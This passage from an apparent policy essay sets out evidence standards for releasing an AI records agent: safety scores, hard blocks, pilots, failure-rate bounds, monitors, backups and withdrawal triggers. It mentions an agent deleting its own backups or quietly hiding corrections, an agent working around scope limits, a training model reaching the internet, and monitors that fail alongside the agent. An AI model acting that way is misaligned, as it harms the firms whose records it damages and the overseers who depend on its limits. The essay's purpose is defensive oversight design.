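| Ability to withdraw | Times from practice drills | Order a drill without warning |

Combining all this evidence into one score could hide a serious weakness. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a score based on an agent's behaviour, its context (the instructions and information it works with), compliance and governance. It uses a geometric mean, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does, but the difference is small. An agent with three scores of 95 and a governance score of 40 would get about 77, compared with 81 from an ordinary average.

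Bousetouane therefore adds "hard blocks", defects that prevent a release regardless of the other scores, and treats missing evidence as a failure to meet the requirement. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the scoring software, and has an interest in promoting the score, but a regulator could adopt both rules without using the score. If the records agent deletes its own backups in a test, that should be a hard block.

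Tests of whether an agent stays within its scope need to give it a realistic reason to break a rule. For example, accountants often lock the books at the end of each month. A tester could ask the agent to correct an invoice in a locked month and see whether it asks for help, unlocks the month, or hides the correction in another month. The developer should report results under both vague and clear instructions, because one added sentence greatly reduced Astra's attacks in AISI's simulations.

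A pilot can make an agent seem more reliable than it is. Firms that volunteer may have unusually tidy records and attentive staff. If the developer leaves out sessions that a person interrupted, it may leave out most of the failures. The developer should also wait before counting any session as successful, because a firm may not notice that an invoice was deleted until it prepares its tax return. A regulator could check the results by choosing 50 firms at random and comparing their databases with the original invoices.

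OpenAI's guidelines suggest finding the causes of past incidents by experiment, for example by removing part of the training or rerunning the model from a point in the record. If the agent made a wrong deletion in 30% of reruns before a repair and in none of 300 afterwards, the rate after the repair is probably below 1% in that situation. This is good evidence that the repair worked there, but weak evidence about other situations.

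It is harder to establish whether the list of incidents is complete. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But outsiders may count differently. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A regulator with a longer list than the developer's should ask the developer to explain every difference.

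OpenAI's arrangement with four outside assessors shows what an independent check might look like. The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. thezvi notes that Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

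Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. These first assessments cover training and internal use. Anyone assessing the records agent for broad release would also need the pilot's logs and a way to reach the pilot's customers without going through the developer.

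Drills matter because a fast off switch, such as OpenAI's Control Room, helps little if people are slow to use it. When a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞. It still took two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff should have paused it within about an hour unless they could show the alert was false.

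### The release decision

Suppose that after a broad release, firms would use the records agent for a million sessions a month, and that the developer has run 10,000 tests without a severe failure. By the rule of three, the agent could cause up to about 300 severe failures a month. A pilot of 100,000 sessions without a severe failure would lower that upper bound to about 30. A safeguard that stops 95% of severe failures would lower it further, to about 1.5.

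The last two rows of the table are invented for comparison, and so is the average loss of $20,000 per severe failure.

| | Severe failures a month | Losses a month |
|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 clean tests | Up to about 300 | $6 million |
| After a clean pilot of 100,000 sessions | Up to about 30 | $600,000 |
| The same pilot, plus a safeguard that stops 95% | Up to about 1.5 | $30,000 |
| Clerks doing the same work (invented) | 5 | $100,000 |
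| Tolerated rate (invented) | 2 | $40,000 |

Thirty is an upper bound, and the true number is probably lower. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, someone who knew only that the pilot had no severe failures would expect about 10 a month, and would see only about a 9% chance that the first month would have none.

Clerks lose records too, so it would be unreasonable to require that the agent lose none. The human baseline would be a rough estimate, because measuring a rate of 5 in a million takes data from several million sessions. There is also good reason to tolerate fewer losses from the agent than from clerks, because one fault in the agent could affect hundreds of firms before anyone notices.

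Delaying release also costs money. Suppose the agent saves firms 40 cents a session, or $400,000 a month. At the more likely rate of 10 severe failures, losses without the safeguard would be $200,000, but clerks would have caused $100,000 of that anyway. Subtracting the additional $100,000 from the savings, each month the developer delays release to build the safeguard costs about $300,000. On these figures alone, the developer should release the agent now and add the safeguard later.

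That calculation treats a dollar saved and a dollar lost as equal, whoever gains or loses it. Thousands of firms each save a small amount, while about ten firms a month lose records they may need to stay in business. Some of the harm reaches the employees and customers of those ten firms, who never chose the agent. The tolerated rate limits how much harm a few people bear for everyone else's convenience.

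The developer can avoid much of this conflict by starting with an agent that only adds entries. Accountants often correct mistakes this way, by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place. A wrong entry could still mislead somebody, but the original record would survive. The developer could sell this version while it builds the safeguard. If the safeguard costs $20,000 a month to run and prevents about $190,000 in losses, the British principle clearly requires it.

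The 95% is the least certain number in the calculation. If the developer planted 100 harmful actions and the safeguard stopped 95, the true share it stops could plausibly be as low as 90%, which would leave about 3 failures a month and miss the target of 2. If it stopped 950 out of 1,000, the true share is unlikely to be much below 94%, which would leave about 1.8 failures a month, within the target.

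Planted actions may also be easier to recognise than real ones. The safeguard's 95% success rate applies to the agent's own failures only if the safeguard and the agent fail independently. A monitor built on a similar model may miss a wrong deletion for the same reason the agent made it. If the safeguard stopped only half of the real failures, 15 a month would remain.

A backup that the agent cannot reach is more independent, because it fails for different reasons, such as a full disk. It still fails if the firm notices the damage too late. For example, if the agent quietly corrupts a customer list and the firm keeps backups for 30 days, someone has to notice within that time. Using both a monitor and a backup makes sense, provided the developer tests them together on the same failures and doesn't just multiply their success rates.

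On this evidence, with 950 of 1,000 planted actions stopped and working backups, a regulator could reasonably allow the full agent at 250,000 sessions a month. Even if the safeguards failed completely, the upper bound would be 7.5 severe failures a month. The developer would also learn how often the agent attempts something harmful, because the safeguards would record each attempt they stopped. After two months at that scale, the developer could ask to expand to a million sessions a month.

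### When the bar should rise

The benefits of a release grow along with the harm, so greater scale alone does not justify demanding a lower failure rate per session. But faults too rare to appear in a pilot will appear in a broad release. A fault that occurs once in a million sessions has about a 10% chance of appearing in a pilot of 100,000 sessions and a 63% chance of appearing in any month with a million sessions. Before expanding, the developer should therefore have a better way to notice and stop such faults, and it should not update every customer's agent on the same day.

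Even a small release should have to meet a higher standard if the agent could cause irreversible harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) includes whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable" as one of the criteria for choosing which capabilities to track most closely. The same criterion works for much smaller harms. In other industries, engineers assess a system's risks and assign it a "safety integrity level", which determines how much they have to reduce those risks. A similar rating for agents could start from what the agent is technically able to do.

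| What the agent can do | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|
| Read public information and draft text | Repeated tests, including hidden instructions in web pages |
| Add entries to business records | The same, plus tests of scope and a small pilot |
| Change or delete records that backups protect | The whole file, including drills in restoring records |
| Change or delete records that nobody can restore | The whole file, a larger pilot, and a delay or measured human approval before each deletion |
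| Change prescriptions | All of this in each kind of hospital, compared with pharmacists' own error rates |
| Run anywhere, from published weights | A case that holds without any safeguard that users can remove |

Publishing the weights is the extreme case because the developer loses most of the file's protections at once. A customer who runs the records agent on its own computers can switch off the monitor, which raises the bound from 1.5 severe failures per million sessions back to 30. Nobody counts the sessions or learns about most of the failures. If a serious fault appears, the developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone use it.

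*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats publishing a model's weights and selling access to a hosted model as different types of deployment, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other. Developers give up control of a model when they publish its weights, so a safety argument that depends on that control no longer holds. The most convincing argument left is that the model cannot do very serious harm, which must remain true even after other people have retrained it to ignore its limits and connected it to better tools.

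The standard of evidence for a broad release is hard to meet for a frontier model and easy to meet for many small models. A weak model that sorts invoices may be safe to publish even if it makes frequent mistakes, because each firm can limit what it can access. Publishing a model's weights also lets firms keep confidential records on their own computers and lets independent researchers study the model without the developer's permission. If equally capable weights are already available, publishing another set adds less risk. It makes sense to host a new and more capable agent for several months before publishing its weights, because the developer can still withdraw a hosted model if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

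### When to narrow or end a release

The developer should decide in advance which conditions would make it withdraw some of the agent's permissions. For the records agent, the conditions could look like this.

| What happens | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| A severe failure reaches a firm | Tells the firm, and limits similar firms to adding entries until it knows the cause |
| Six severe failures reach firms in one month | Limits every firm to adding entries |
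| The safeguards stop fewer than 90% of harmful attempts | Returns to the size of the pilot |
| The agent tries to work around a limit, even unsuccessfully | Removes the permission involved until it has found and fixed the cause |
| Monitoring or backups stop working | Limits the agent to adding entries, automatically |
| The model, its permissions or its supervision change substantially | Repeats the relevant tests and a pilot |
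| A severe failure recurs after its repair, or the developer concealed one | Ends the release |

If the true rate were two severe failures a month, six or more would occur in fewer than 2% of months, so six is strong evidence that the rate is higher. But by then six firms would have lost their records. The attempts that the safeguards stop give an earlier warning. If the safeguards stop 95% of harmful attempts, they should stop about 19 for every one that gets through. A jump in stopped attempts suggests that the agent has become worse. If the safeguards stop 15 attempts in a month and five get through, they are stopping only 75%, and the developer's assumption of independence is probably wrong.

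The condition about unsuccessful attempts follows thezvi's suggestion that blocked attempts should count as incidents. An agent that tries to unlock the books and fails does no damage, but it may succeed at a firm with weaker controls.

Withdrawing permissions is usually better than switching the agent off, because firms that depend on it can keep working. It also makes the developer more likely to act on weak evidence, since a false alarm slows customers down for a few days instead of cutting off their whole service. Ending the release makes sense when the developer no longer understands the failures or when nobody can trust its reports. A regulator should be able to order either step if the developer does not take it, and an independent assessor should agree before the agent gets its permissions back.

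### Do files like this become paperwork?

Feakins and colleagues call the danger "paper safety", meaning documents used to approve a decision somebody has already made. They discuss an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. His worry is understandable, because a team whose job is to argue that its agent is safe will notice the supporting evidence and explain away the rest.

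David Robinson's experience strengthens this objection. He wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He had also helped draft the Preparedness Framework. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the company's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, and that people needed to look deeper than rules and laws and "talk about culture." People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* also quotes OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

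Robinson is probably right that no document can make hurried managers careful. But a file can still help a careful employee at a hurried company point to a missing test or a target the agent failed to reach. The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines is useful for the same reason, but only if someone is willing to write an unwelcome one. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, for reasons the two sides dispute, asked its board to protect open discussion of safety, according to Financial Express.

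A regulator can check whether the files affect the company's decisions by asking how many releases it delayed, narrowed or abandoned because of a file, and how many dissent reports led to a change. If the answer to both is none after 20 releases, the reviews are probably a formality. The developer could also plant a serious mistake in a draft safety case and see whether its reviewers find it, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays to test screeners.

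thezvi raises a harder problem when he worries about "the enumeration pattern" in OpenAI's guidelines, presumably because a list of risks leaves out whatever nobody thought of. A hazard log has the same weakness. Limited permissions and backups help here because they reduce the damage from some failures that are not on the list. The developer can also report what share of the pilot's failures were missing from its log. If most of them were, it does not understand the agent well enough to expand the release.

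### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Although nobody can prove that two severe failures per million sessions are acceptable and three are not, a developer that releases an agent without a threshold has still accepted some number of failures, without telling anyone what that number is.

The exact tolerated rate often has little effect on the decision. For the records agent, any tolerated rate from 2 to 29 per million means refusing the release after the pilot alone and allowing it with the tested safeguards. A threshold below 2, or of 30 or more, would change the decision. A regulator could publish that range with its decision so that critics could see whether their own threshold would have changed it.

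When a release decision depends on the maximum acceptable rate of severe failures, the people who might lose their records should have some say in that limit, along with the firms that save money by using the agent. The developer should also set the limit before the pilot begins. Otherwise, if the pilot suggests a rate of four severe failures per million sessions, the developer could set the limit at five so that the agent passes.
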